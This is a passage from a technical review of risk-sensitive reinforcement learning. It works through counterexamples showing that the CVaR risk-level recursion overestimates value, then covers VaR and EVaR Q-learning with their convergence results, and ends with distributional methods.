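The example adds one action to the two-stage version of lottery A and sets α to 0.5. A fair coin sends the learner to state U or V. In U, a risky action gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, while a safe action gives 0. In V, the payoff is always 10.

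The risky action gives lottery A, with a CVaR of −14, and the safe action gives lottery B, with a CVaR of 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

Let x be the weight, from 0 to 1, that the adversary puts on U. Because α is 0.5 and the coin is fair, x is also the new risk level in U, and the level in V is 1 − x. U contributes x·CVaR_x to the total, and V contributes 10(1 − x).

For the risky action, the worst share x of outcomes in U contains only the payoff of −50 as long as x is at most 0.4, so U contributes −50x. Above 0.4, the tail also contains some of the payoff of 100, and U contributes −20 + 100(x − 0.4), or 100x − 60. Adding the contribution from V gives 10 − 60x on the lower range and 90x − 50 on the upper one. The value for the risky action is thus

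max(10 − 60x, 90x − 50),

and the value for the safe action is 10 − 10x.

| Adversary's weight x on U | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 10 | −14 | 4 | 40 |
| Safe action | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Higher of the two | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 |

The correct calculation finds each action's lowest value over x (−14 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one) and then picks the larger, 0. The recursion takes the higher of the two actions' values at each x and then finds the lowest of these, which is 4 at x = 0.6, a CVaR that no policy achieves.

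Stanko and Macek's sorting method exposes the mistake by converting the stored CVaR values into a return distribution. For state U, the table stores the safe action's CVaR at levels up to 0.6 and the risky action's CVaR above that. These entries convert to a return of 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4, as if the learner could have some of the risky action's gains without its losses. Combined with V, the distribution is 0 with probability 0.3, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.2. Its CVaR is indeed 4, but no choice of action produces this distribution.

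A finer grid of risk levels does not help, because the calculation above already allowed every value of x. With only the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, linear interpolation gives 5. Adding the level 0.6 lowers this to 4, and it stays at 4 when more levels are added.

Randomizing does not help either, although it closes similar gaps in many games. Suppose the learner takes the risky action with probability 0.1. If the adversary had to use the same x for both actions, the weighted average of the two values would be at least 4 for every x. But the CVaR of the return includes the randomness in the learner's choice of action, so the adversary can also put extra weight on the risky action. The true CVaR of this mixture is −1.4. Hau and colleagues point out that CVaR is convex in the distribution of returns, so a mixture of policies never does better than the best policy in it.

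### The same problem with a threshold

The primal form solves the example correctly. At α = 0.5, it maximizes η − 2 × (expected shortfall below η). For any η from 0 to 10, state V gives a reward of 10 and so leaves no shortfall. In U, the safe action leaves a shortfall of η, while the risky action leaves an expected shortfall of 0.4(η + 50), which is at least 20. The safe action is therefore better, and since the learner reaches U half the time, the overall expected shortfall is η/2. The objective is then η − 2 × η/2 = 0 for every η in this range. It is negative for all other thresholds, so the method returns the safe action and the correct CVaR of 0.

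Choosing the policy and choosing the threshold are both maximizations, which can be done in either order, so there is no gap here. VaR has a valid risk-level recursion for the same reason. Its decomposition takes a maximum over risk levels, whereas CVaR's takes a minimum.

### From a wrong value to a wrong policy

At x = 0.6 the two actions tie, so a learner that follows the recursion might still pick the safe one by luck. But the wrong value can make an earlier choice wrong. If the learner could decline the coin toss for a sure payoff of 2, it would accept the toss because the recursion gives it a value of 4, even though the toss is worth at most 0.

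Hau and colleagues also give an example in which the recursion picks the wrong action in U. The coin is still fair, the reward in V is now 200, and U has three actions. The table shows the CVaR of the whole return for each action.

| Action in U | Payoffs and probabilities | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Moderate gamble | −100 (0.5), 400 (0.5) | −100 | 50 | 100 |
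| Large gamble | −600 (0.25), 600 (0.75) | −200 | 0 | 133.3 |

At α = 0.5 the moderate gamble is best, with a CVaR of 50, but the recursion never selects it. Measured from U, the moderate gamble has a lower CVaR than the safe action at every risk level below 0.5, and a lower CVaR than the large gamble at every level from 0.5 upwards. The recursion assigns the problem a value of 100 but chooses either the safe action or the large gamble, both of which have a true CVaR of 0.

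Raising the stakes of the large gamble can make the loss arbitrarily large. Hau and colleagues also show that variations on the example make the recursion fail at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

### The CVaR evaluation gap

Godbout and Durand trace the failure to how the recursion evaluates policies. They consider policies that choose actions based on the current state and risk level. They define such a policy's CVaR evaluation gap as the value the recursion assigns to it minus the true CVaR of its return.

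The recursion never gives a value below the true CVaR, because multiplying the adversary's factors along each trajectory always gives a distortion that static CVaR also allows. But some distortions of whole trajectories that static CVaR allows do not correspond to any set of step-by-step factors.

In the three-action example, value iteration can return a policy that takes the safe action in U at risk levels up to 0.5 and the large gamble at higher levels. When the recursion starts from α = 0.5, its adversary does best to leave the coin fair. The level in U is then 0.5, so the learner takes the safe action, and the recursion gives a value of 100, the average of 0 and 200.

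The true CVaR is 0, because the worst half of the trajectories are exactly those that pass through U. The adversary could match this by doubling the probability of U, but it doesn't, because that would raise the risk level there to 1 and the policy would switch to the large gamble, whose mean is 300. In an actual run, the learner always arrives in U with a level of 0.5 and takes the safe action. The recursion therefore overestimates the CVaR, because it includes the effect of a switch that the learner never makes.

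Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test. For a given policy, take the distortion of whole trajectories that yields the true CVaR, and try to assign a risk level to every point on every possible trajectory so that three constraints hold:

- The level starts at α and ends at α times the factor by which the distortion multiplies that trajectory's probability.
- The levels in the possible next states, weighted by the true transition probabilities, average to the current level.
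- At the assigned level, the policy picks the action that the trajectory actually contains.

They prove that the gap is zero if and only if such an assignment exists for at least one optimal distortion. In the example, the distortion doubles the probability of the trajectory through U, so the level on that trajectory must end at 1. The safe action has only one outcome, so the level in U must also be 1. But the policy takes the safe action only at levels up to 0.5, so no such assignment exists.

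The recursion evaluates Markov policies correctly because they ignore the risk level and so automatically meet the constraint on actions. It is also correct for some policies that do use the risk level. If the learner takes the moderate gamble at levels of 0.5 or more and the safe action below that, the recursion's value and the true CVaR are both 50, which is the optimum for α = 0.5. Value iteration does not select this policy because it assigns another policy a value of 100.

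The method may therefore be repairable for a single starting level. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has a gap-free version that uses risk levels. They also don't know how to detect a gap without separately computing the true CVaR, which would defeat the purpose of the recursion.

### One policy for every risk level

In general, a single risk-level policy also cannot work for every α, whatever algorithm produces it. Godbout and Durand prove this using the same three-action example with three different starting levels.

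| Starting α | Best action in U | Risk level on reaching U | Best threshold η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Moderate gamble | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.75 | Large gamble | 0.5 | 600 |

Under the best policy for each α, half of the trajectories through U belong to the overall tail, so the risk level at U is 0.5 for all three values of α. A single policy would have to take a different action for each α in the same state at the same risk level. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each α of interest.

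The same restriction applies to a budget planner that solves for one threshold but not to a table that covers all budgets, although they attribute it to budget methods in general. In U, the safe action has the smallest expected shortfall for thresholds below 100, the moderate gamble for thresholds between 100 and 400, and the large gamble for thresholds above 400, so each threshold in the last column leads to the right action. The optimal value table in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) likewise does not depend on the risk level, which appears only in the formula for the best initial budget.

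The budget works here because it records the cut-off for a bad outcome, which depends on the whole return distribution, including what happens in V. A risk level of 0.5 in U sets how much of the remaining distribution counts as bad, but the right action also depends on how bad a payoff of −100 or −600 is relative to the outcomes in the other branch.

### Which algorithms the refutation reaches

The counterexamples undermine the optimality claims of methods that maximize over actions inside the risk-level recursion.

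- **Value iteration on risk levels.** Chow and colleagues' fixed point is only an upper bound on the best CVaR, the greedy policy may be suboptimal, and the error need not vanish as the grid becomes finer. Their theorem that static CVaR equals the worst expected return under a limited distortion budget still holds.
- **Stanko and Macek's methods.** Their faster value iteration solves the same recursion, so Hau and colleagues' result contradicts its optimality too. CVaR Q-learning learns from the same inflated values.
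- **Reformulations as games.** Ding and Feinberg (2022), in *Sequential Optimization of CVaR*, reduced the problem to a robust MDP, and in *CVaR Optimization for MDPs* they reduced it to a zero-sum game between two players. According to Hau and colleagues, both papers implicitly assume the missing saddle point.
- **Learning under model uncertainty.** *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes over the same Bellman equation for a learner that is unsure which MDP it faces.

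Hau and colleagues say the problem also affects two methods from 2019, a motion planner for automated vehicles and a safety-analysis method by Margaret Chapman and co-workers.

CVaR Q-learning is partly protected because it acts on a running threshold instead of a risk level. In the two-action example at α = 0.5, the inflated return distribution has a VaR of 10, and with that threshold the learner correctly takes the safe action. In the three-action example, the VaR is 200, and the learner correctly takes the moderate gamble. But it still chooses its first action by comparing CVaR values in the table, so it would choose the coin toss over a sure payoff of 2.

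The saddle-point problem does not arise in methods based on the primal form. These include Bäuerle and Ott's budget recursion, the Q-learning algorithms of Muni and colleagues and of Kim and Min, and the policy-gradient and actor-critic algorithms in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014), which adjust a policy's parameters directly. Nested methods are also unaffected, because they optimize another objective and are not claimed to optimize static CVaR.

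Despite the refutation, the risk-level recursion can still give correct values. In the earlier example with a first reward of 0 or 100, it correctly gives 25 at α = 0.5. Nobody has established how common large gaps are in practical problems. A user can check individual results because neither the recursion nor the interpolation between levels can underestimate the best achievable CVaR. If simulated runs of the returned policy have a CVaR equal to the recursion's value, up to sampling error, the policy is optimal. If their CVaR is lower, the policy is suboptimal or the value is too high, and the simulation alone cannot show which.

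## Value-at-risk and entropic value-at-risk: convergence for the whole return

A designer who wants a static objective can avoid the difficulties of CVaR by choosing another risk measure. VaR has a valid risk-level recursion and can be estimated by regression, but it is not coherent. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is coherent, and a search over a single number reduces it to problems that a learner can solve with an ordinary table of states and actions. Both measures have Q-learning algorithms with convergence theorems.

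A VaR objective is also easy to explain. If a policy's VaR at α = 0.05 is 40, its return is at least 40 with probability at least 95%. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) lists reliability in cloud computing and counterparty risk in finance among the uses of such guarantees.

### Why VaR splits by risk level

A learner that wants a return of at least z may miss that target with probability at most α. It can divide this allowance among the possible next states, so that the allowances o(s′), weighted by the transition probabilities, average to no more than α. The target is achievable if the learner can keep the probability of missing it within the allowance in every next state. The VaR is the highest achievable target:

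VaR_α(Z) = max over o of { min over s′ of VaR_{o(s′)}(Z | s′) }, where Σ P(s′) o(s′) ≤ α.

Hau and colleagues prove this decomposition in the 2023 paper that refuted the CVaR recursion. Here the learner chooses the levels to maximize the result, whereas in CVaR an adversary chooses them to minimize it. The learner can therefore choose levels and policy in either order. The remaining minimum over next states does not invalidate the decomposition, because the learner can choose its actions in each next state separately.

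The two-action example in which the CVaR recursion failed begins with a fair coin flip that leads to V or U. V gives a reward of 10. In U, the safe action gives 0, and the risky action gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. The table shows the VaR of the whole return.

| α | Risky action | Safe action | VaR recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to just below 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
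| 0.5 to just below 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 to just below 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The recursion gives the better action's VaR in every row. At α = 0.3, for example, it can allow a level of 0.4 in U and 0.2 in V. The risky action then has a VaR of 100 in U and the return in V is 10, so the minimum is 10.

No single policy achieves every value in the last column, so we cannot use the column to find the best CVaR. Averaging its values over levels up to 0.5 gives 6, but the best achievable CVaR at level 0.5 is 0. VaR uses only one level at a time, and for each level some policy achieves the value shown.

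The example also shows a drawback of choosing VaR. At α = 0.3, the learner takes the risky action even though it loses 50 in a fifth of runs and has a CVaR of −30, compared with 0 for the safe action.

Li, Zhong and Brandeau published a similar recursion in 2022, which they presented as computing the lowest value that qualifies as a quantile. Hau and colleagues show that it computes the highest one, which is the VaR as defined here. For the lowest quantile, the allowances must average strictly less than α. The two quantiles can differ when returns take finitely many values, as they do in a finite MDP with a finite horizon.

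### Drawing the next risk level at random

The recursion above still requires the transition probabilities, because they appear in the limit on the allowances. It also requires a constrained optimization at every update. The 2024 algorithm avoids both with the operator

(Tq)(s,α,a) = VaR_α( r(s,a) + γ max_b q(s′,b,u) ),

where s′ is the random next state and u is an independent random risk level, uniform between 0 and 1.

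This works because evaluating a quantile function at a uniformly random level produces a random draw with those quantiles, which is a standard way to simulate random variables. In the example, the best VaR in U is 0 at levels below 0.4 and 100 from 0.4 up to 1, so a uniform level produces 0 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Combining this with the payoff of 10 in V gives 0, 10 and 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The last column of the table shows the quantiles of this mixture.

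Hau and colleagues prove that applying this operator repeatedly gives the best VaR over all history-dependent policies, for every state and risk level. A learner can estimate the right-hand side from observed transitions because it is a quantile of sampled values.

### Estimating the quantile from samples

Quantile regression estimates a quantile by minimizing an expected loss, and its gradient steps work like RaQL's threshold updates. The estimate rises by an amount proportional to α if the sampled target is above it and falls by an amount proportional to 1 − α if the target is below it.

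The quantile may not be unique. For lottery B at α = 0.5, every number from 0 to 10 minimizes the loss. An estimate can therefore converge to a value below the VaR of 10, or keep moving among the minimizers without converging.

Using two grids addresses the underestimation. The lower grid rounds every risk level down to a multiple of 1/J, and the upper grid rounds it up to the next multiple. Any solution of the quantile regression is at or below the true VaR on the lower grid and at or above it on the upper grid. At level 0, the lower grid uses the lowest reward the problem allows at every step. A policy based on the lower grid is guaranteed to have a VaR at least as high as that grid's value for the starting state.

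To stop the drift, Hau and colleagues change the loss. The Huber loss, a common way to smooth quantile regression, is not enough. If a payoff is −1 or 1 with equal odds, a Huber loss with a smoothing width of 0.5 has every number from −0.5 to 0.5 as a minimizer. Their soft-quantile loss has a parameter κ between 0 and 1 and produces these gradient steps:

| Gap δ | Step before multiplying by the step size |
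|---|---|
| δ ≥ κ | α (1 + κ(δ − κ)) |
| 0 ≤ δ < κ | αδ/κ |
| −κ ≤ δ < 0 | (1 − α)δ/κ |
| δ < −κ | −(1 − α)(1 + κ(\|δ\| − κ)) |

The step always grows with the gap, so the solution is unique. With κ = 1, the steps are αδ and (1 − α)δ, as in the expectile update described earlier. As κ approaches 0, the steps approach those of quantile regression.

The parameter κ has to be small relative to the scale of the rewards. For lottery A at α = 0.5, the VaR is 10, but the soft-quantile solution is 25 (the mean) with κ = 1, about 21 with κ = 0.1, and about 10.005 with κ = 0.01.

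### The algorithm and its convergence theorem

VaR Q-learning stores an entry Q(t,s,j,a) for each number of remaining steps t, state s, risk level j/J and action a. After observing a reward r and a next state s′, it makes the update

Q(t,s,j,a) ← Q(t,s,j,a) + λ · average over j′ of g( r + γ max_b Q(t−1,s′,j′,b) − Q(t,s,j,a) ),

where λ is the step size and g is the step from the table above, at α = j/J. The average covers all J levels in the next state, so the learner does not have to draw a random one.

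The table converges with probability 1 if the observed next states follow the true transition probabilities and the step sizes for every entry meet Watkins and Dayan's conditions.

The theorem also covers undiscounted problems, because the horizon is finite. The proof divides the error in each entry by 2ᵗ, where t is the number of steps left. An entry with t steps left depends only on entries with t − 1 steps left, so if two tables differ by at most d in those entries, they differ by at most d in the updated entry. Dividing by 2ᵗ instead of 2ᵗ⁻¹ halves the scaled difference, so the operator is a contraction with factor 1/2 even when γ = 1.

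The limit approximates the best VaR, with one error from the grid and another from κ. Solving the upper grid as well bounds the grid error, but the theorem does not bound the error from κ. A positive κ can put the estimate slightly above the quantile, as in lottery A, so the lower grid's guarantee holds exactly only for the ordinary quantile loss.

There is no useful bound on the speed of learning either. The proof's contraction factor for an average gradient step is below 1 by less than κ²/(2J), which is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ when κ = 0.0001 and J = 256.

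### Acting on the learned table

The learner also needs to know how its risk level changes from step to step. It can work this out from the table, without the transition probabilities:

1. It rounds α down to the grid and takes the action with the largest entry at that level.
2. After receiving a reward r, it computes the return it still needs, τ = (Q − r)/γ, where Q is the entry for the action it took.
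3. In the next state, it moves to the lowest risk level whose best entry is at least τ, and again takes the best action there.

The target τ changes like Stanko and Macek's running threshold, but the learner uses it to look up a risk level. In the example at α = 0.3, the initial target is 10. If the coin leads to U, the lowest level that offers at least 10 is 0.4, and the learner takes the risky action. If the coin leads to V, level 0 is enough. The true average of these levels is 0.2, within the allowance of 0.3.

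When no level reaches the target, the published procedure moves to the highest level on the grid, a choice its pseudocode labels arbitrary. At that level the learner ranks actions by nearly their best possible outcome, so it may take large risks once it has missed its target. A designer could switch to a cautious policy at this point without lowering the guaranteed VaR.

### Results in seven domains

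Hau and colleagues tested the method on seven small problems, with a horizon of 100 steps and γ = 0.9. They used 4,096 risk levels and ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes. The table shows the 25% quantile of the return.

| Domain | VaR policy | Distributional VaR | Nested VaR | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | −9.11 | −9.20 | −86.10 | −9.72 |
| Inventory 1 | 237.05 | 234.75 | 202.49 | 234.60 |
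| Inventory 2 | 968.31 | 953.00 | 953.00 | 957.45 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −18.21 | −20.00 | −2.95 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.14 |
| Population control | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 |
| Riverswim | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.8 |

The new policy is best in five domains and ties with the distributional and nested policies in the other two. Policies optimized for CVaR and EVaR also tie in those two domains and do worse in the rest, but they were designed for different objectives. The distributional baseline is a more informative comparison, since it learns return quantiles but chooses actions by a different rule. It nearly matches the new policy in cliff walking, yet does worse than a policy that ignores risk in three domains.

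The grids also bound how much better any policy could do. In the second inventory problem, the lower and upper values are 967.60 and 970.08, so the simulated result of 968.31 is within about 0.2% of the best possible. The gap between the two values narrowed as the number of levels rose from 16 to 256 and then to 4,096. Policies based on the upper grid sometimes did worse than the lower grid's value, which supports using the lower grid to choose actions.

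This comparison tests the grid and the rule for acting. A separate experiment tested learning from samples, using 256 levels and values of κ from 0.0001 down to 0. In every case, the distance between the learned quantiles and the dynamic programming solution fell towards zero as the number of samples grew. The theorem requires a positive κ, so it does not cover κ = 0. It also requires a separate table for each number of remaining steps, but the researchers dropped the separate tables to save computation. This probably changed little, because a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of only about 0.00003.

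### Entropic value-at-risk

EVaR starts from a measure that is not coherent, the entropic risk measure (ERM):

ERM_β(X) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)].

From here on, β is this measure's risk parameter and no longer a step size. ERM approaches the mean as β falls to 0 and the worst case as β grows. It fails positive homogeneity because doubling all payoffs has the same effect on attitudes to risk as doubling β. EVaR removes this dependence on scale by taking the best value over all β:

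EVaR_α(X) = sup over β > 0 of { ERM_β(X) + log(α)/β }.

Since log(α) is negative, the second term is a penalty, and it is largest for small β. The dual form shows that EVaR is coherent, since it expresses EVaR as the lowest expected payoff over all distributions whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true one is at most log(1/α). The KL divergence is the average, under the altered distribution, of the logarithm of the factor by which each probability changes.

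CVaR caps each of these factors at 1/α, whereas EVaR limits only their average logarithm. EVaR therefore allows every distribution that CVaR allows, so it is never higher than CVaR. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) describes EVaR as a close approximation to VaR and CVaR, but EVaR can be much more cautious than either. At α = 0.5, lottery A has a VaR of 10, a CVaR of −14 and an EVaR of about −31.4.

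### Why a risk-level recursion for EVaR fails

Ni and Lai proposed a risk-level recursion for EVaR in 2022. As in CVaR's recursion, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state and the risk level there by the same factor. The EVaR recursion also requires the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones to be at most log(1/α).

CVaR's recursion is at least correct for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues show that Ni and Lai's recursion for EVaR is not, using an example without any decisions. Two states are equally likely and pay 1 and 0, and α = 0.75. Because a risk level cannot exceed 1, the recursion lets the adversary multiply a state's probability by at most 1/0.75, which raises the probability of the state that pays 0 to at most 2/3. The recursion therefore gives 1/3, which is the CVaR. The true EVaR is about 0.14, because the KL limit alone would let the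 adversary raise that probability to about 0.86.

The error comes from applying CVaR's cap on individual factors to a measure that limits only an average. For a fixed policy, a valid decomposition must limit the total divergence, which by the chain rule for KL divergence equals the divergence over next states plus the average divergence within them. Hau and colleagues use this to derive a correct version in which the adversary chooses the next risk levels separately from the factors, subject to the total limit. In the example, nothing random happens after the first step, so the adversary can use the whole limit on that step.

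Even the corrected version fails when the learner also chooses the policy, because it takes a minimum over the adversary's choices and so has the same saddle-point gap as CVaR's recursion.

### A tower property and a search over one number

The definition of EVaR as a supremum over β avoids risk levels altogether. For a fixed β, the entropic risk measure has the tower property that CVaR lacks:

ERM_β(Z) = ERM_β( ERM_β(Z | s₁) ).

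This holds because the definition makes exp(−β ERM_β(Z | s₁)) equal to E[exp(−βZ) | s₁]. Averaging over s₁ gives E[exp(−βZ)] by the ordinary tower property, and taking logarithms recovers ERM_β(Z). In the two-stage version of lottery A at β = 0.01, the entropic risk is about 12.8 in U and 10 in V. Applying the measure to these two values gives 11.4, the same as for the lottery in a single draw.

Without discounting, static and nested entropic risk are therefore identical. Among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution, only the mean and the worst case have this property, but that theorem does not apply to entropic risk, which is not coherent.

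Finding the best EVaR then takes two maximizations, which can be done in either order:

best EVaR = sup over β of { max over π of ERM_β(Z) + log(α)/β }.

The outer search resembles the search for a threshold in CVaR's primal form, but the inner problem needs no budget. Earlier rewards multiply E[exp(−βZ)] by a constant, so they do not affect which action is best.

This simplicity comes from the objective, and a user who wants a high CVaR can end up with a much lower one by maximizing EVaR. In the earlier example with a first reward of 0 or 100, the policy with the highest EVaR at α = 0.5 picks lottery B in both cases. Its EVaR is about 4.25 and its CVaR is 5, although another policy achieves a CVaR of 25.

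### Q-learning for the total reward

Su and colleagues apply this idea to problems without discounting. They argue that discounting has no natural justification in many robotics tasks and games, which end in a terminal state. Their theory assumes that every stationary policy eventually reaches an absorbing state with zero reward.

That assumption makes the expected return finite, but not the entropic risk. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode continues with probability 0.9, so the expected return is −10. With each step, the probability that the episode is still running falls by a factor of 0.9, while exp(−β × return) grows by a factor of exp(β). The entropic risk is therefore minus infinity once β reaches about 0.105. EVaR stays finite because its definition allows a smaller β.

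For a fixed β, let z = r + max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) be the surprise after a transition. The update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + λ (1 − exp(−βz)).

This update is a gradient step on the loss (exp(−βz) − 1)/β + z, and the entropic risk is the only minimizer of the expected loss. It belongs to the single-loop family described earlier, with u(z) = 1 − exp(−βz). A good surprise raises an entry by at most λ, while a bad one lowers it by an amount that grows exponentially with the size of the surprise. At β = 0.1, a surprise of 50 adds about 0.99λ, and a surprise of −50 subtracts about 147λ.

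The usual contraction proof fails without discounting, so Su and colleagues rely on weaker properties of the Bellman operator. The operator preserves order, its output rises by at most c when a constant c is added to the table, and it has a unique fixed point if the optimal values are finite. The table then converges with probability 1 under the usual sampling and step-size conditions, provided z stays between two limits chosen in advance.

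The condition on z is the theorem's weak point. If z leaves the allowed range, the algorithm sets the value to minus infinity, on the assumption that β is too large. Limits that are too tight can therefore rule out a good β, and limits that are too loose make a bad one slower to detect. The researchers estimate the limits with a heuristic and acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish an unbounded value from a chance run of bad samples.

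To optimize EVaR, the learner runs this update for a finite list of values of β and picks the best one. The values are spaced so that the penalty log(1/α)/β falls by a chosen tolerance δ from each to the next. Entropic risk never increases with β, so skipping the values in between loses at most δ. The list ends when the penalty is no larger than δ. If the starting β is small enough, the algorithm converges to a stationary policy whose EVaR is within δ of the best.

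One transition updates the tables for every β, so a longer list requires more computation but no extra experience. The starting value is 8δ/R², where R is the estimated range of returns. With R = 100, δ = 1 and α = 0.5, the list has about 870 values. The estimate of R is another heuristic, and Su and colleagues say it is unclear whether a safe starting value can be found without knowing the model.

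### Tests on cliff walking and gambler's ruin

The tests used two small domains, cliff walking and gambler's ruin. In both, at α = 0.2, the difference between the learned EVaR and the exact value from a linear program fell to about zero after roughly 20,000 samples. Across six random seeds in cliff walking, the standard deviation of the EVaR was 0.015.

In cliff walking, the robot moves as intended with probability 0.91. It earns 2 at the goal and loses between 0.5 and 0.9 when it steps off the cliff. Su and colleagues ran the policies for α = 0.2 and α = 0.6 for 48,000 episodes of 20,000 steps each. The cautious policy's returns were between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1.92, while the other's were between −1 and 2, with a mean of −0.074.

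These numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that both policies are optimal. EVaR can't exceed the mean, so the policy for α = 0.6 has an EVaR of at most −0.074. The cautious policy earned a positive return in every simulated episode, so it should have a higher EVaR at α = 0.6 too. The 20,000-step cutoff on episodes might explain this if the α = 0.6 policy takes very long to reach the goal. Otherwise the learner did not find the best policy for α = 0.6. The published convergence plots cover only α = 0.2, though the paper states that the conclusion applies to every α.

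### What changes with discounting

Because entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, a discount factor changes the risk parameter from one step to the next:

ERM_β(r + γZ′) = ERM_β( r + γ ERM_{γβ}(Z′ | s′) ).

After t steps, the parameter is βγᵗ, so the learner gets closer to risk-neutral over time. The best policy depends on the time but not on earlier rewards, and a learner would need a table for each value of the parameter. A finite number of tables can be enough, because a risk-neutral table is a good approximation once βγᵗ is small. In a finite MDP, discounted returns are bounded, so the entropic risk is finite for every β.

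Using the same β at every step would be simpler and would make the Bellman operator a contraction. However, the learner would then optimize a nested objective instead of the entropic risk of the discounted return, and the objective would no longer be linked to EVaR.

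## Learning the whole return distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full probability distribution of the return for each state and action. For a fixed policy, the learner can compute any risk measure, including CVaR, from this distribution. However, choosing the action with the best CVaR in each state optimizes neither static nor nested CVaR, and the corrected methods with the best guarantees again track a running budget.

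### The distributional Bellman equation

Let Z(s,a) be the random return from taking action a in state s and following a policy π afterwards. It satisfies

Z(s,a) = R + γ Z(S′,A′) in distribution,

where R and S′ are the random reward and next state, and A′ is the action π takes there. To compute the right-hand side, take the return distribution of each possible next state, multiply its returns by γ, add the reward, and mix the results in proportion to the transition probabilities.

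For a fixed policy, this operation is a contraction in the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between two distributions' quantiles at the same level. Suppose two tables of distributions are at most d apart in every entry. Adding a reward shifts both distributions equally, and discounting multiplies the distance by γ. Mixing over next states cannot increase the distance, because we can compare the returns through each next state separately. The updated tables are therefore at most γd apart. The policy's true return distributions are the only ones the operation leaves unchanged, a result that *ADDQ* (2025), a paper on a distributional form of Q-learning, restates from earlier work.

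CVaR averages the quantiles up to level α, so two return distributions at distance d have CVaRs that differ by at most d/α. An accurate estimate of a Markov policy's return distribution therefore gives the policy's static CVaR for every α, without a budget in the state. But at α = 0.05, the error in CVaR can be 20 times the distance between the estimated and true distributions.

### Storing and learning a distribution

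A table can hold only finitely many numbers per distribution. The categorical representation, introduced in 2017 with the C51 algorithm, fixes a grid of possible returns and learns their probabilities. If a return lies between two grid points, the update splits its probability between them, preserving the mean. The quantile representation fixes the probabilities instead. It stores N equally likely returns θ₁, …, θ_N, where θᵢ estimates the quantile at level (i − ½)/N.

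Both can distort the tail, as lottery A shows.

| Representation | Stored distribution | Mean | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −50 (0.2), 10 (0.5), 100 (0.3) | 25 | −14 |
| Grid of −50, 0, 50, 100 | −50 (0.2), 0 (0.4), 50 (0.1), 100 (0.3) | 25 | −20 |
| Four quantiles | −50, 10, 10, 100 | 17.5 | −20 |
| Ten quantiles | −50 twice, 10 five times, 100 three times | 25 | −14 |

The categorical approximation never understates risk if the grid covers all returns, because splitting a payoff between grid points spreads the distribution out. The quantile approximation can overstate or understate risk, and it can omit a rare disaster. With 100 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.005, so the approximation omits a disaster with probability 0.004.

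Quantile temporal-difference learning estimates the returns θᵢ from single transitions. The learner forms N targets r + γθⱼ(s′,a′), one for each quantile of the next state and action, and makes the update

θᵢ ← θᵢ + β [ (i − ½)/N − share of targets below θᵢ ].

This is quantile regression, as in VaR Q-learning, except that all quantiles use the same next action. In *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind*, Bäuerle and Vasileiadis (2026) write that the quantile representation gives unbiased gradients and that the Bellman operator remains a contraction after projection onto N quantiles. Rowland and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in the tabular case with a fixed policy, the learning rule converges with probability 1 to fixed points of such projected operators. They needed a different proof than Q-learning's because the size of each step depends only on how many targets lie below the estimate,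 not on how far away they are. The limit is still an approximation, which improves as N grows.

Implicit quantile networks take a level u as an extra input and return the quantile at that level, instead of using fixed levels. Averaging the output over levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the mean, and drawing them uniformly between 0 and α gives CVaR. Other ways of drawing the levels give other distorted expectations. A risk-averse player can therefore use the same network as a risk-neutral one and change only how it samples u. Théate and Ernst (2022) make this point when they review the method in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

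### Ties break the contraction

Ordinary distributional Q-learning builds its targets from the next action with the highest mean. The means converge as in Q-learning, but the distributions may not. Suppose two actions have the same mean, one giving 25 for certain and the other giving lottery A. A tiny change in the estimates can change which action is chosen, and the distribution stored for the previous state then changes with it. The mean stays at 25 while the CVaR at α = 0.5 swings between 25 and −14.

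The optimality operator is not a contraction on distributions. *Learning to Control Coupled-Dynamics Environments with Joint Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that control still converges when there is a single optimal policy, because the greedy choice stops changing once the value estimates are accurate enough.

In 2023, Achab and colleagues removed the need for a unique optimum by tracking only the randomness of the first transition. Bäuerle and Vasileiadis report that the resulting operators are contractions for control as well as for evaluation. This approach helps a risk-neutral learner, but it discards the randomness of later transitions, which static CVaR needs. In the two-stage lottery, the means after the first step are 40 and 10 with equal odds, so the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 10 instead of −14.

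### Choosing cautious actions from the distribution

The obvious way to make the learner risk-averse is to replace the mean with CVaR. In every state, the learner then picks the action whose stored distribution has the highest CVaR at level α, both when acting and when building its targets. Théate and Ernst use a similar rule that ranks actions by a weighted average of the mean and a tail measure such as VaR or CVaR. Their stated goal is to maximize the expected return while limiting the probability of a very low return, and they acknowledge that their rule is not exactly equivalent to this goal.

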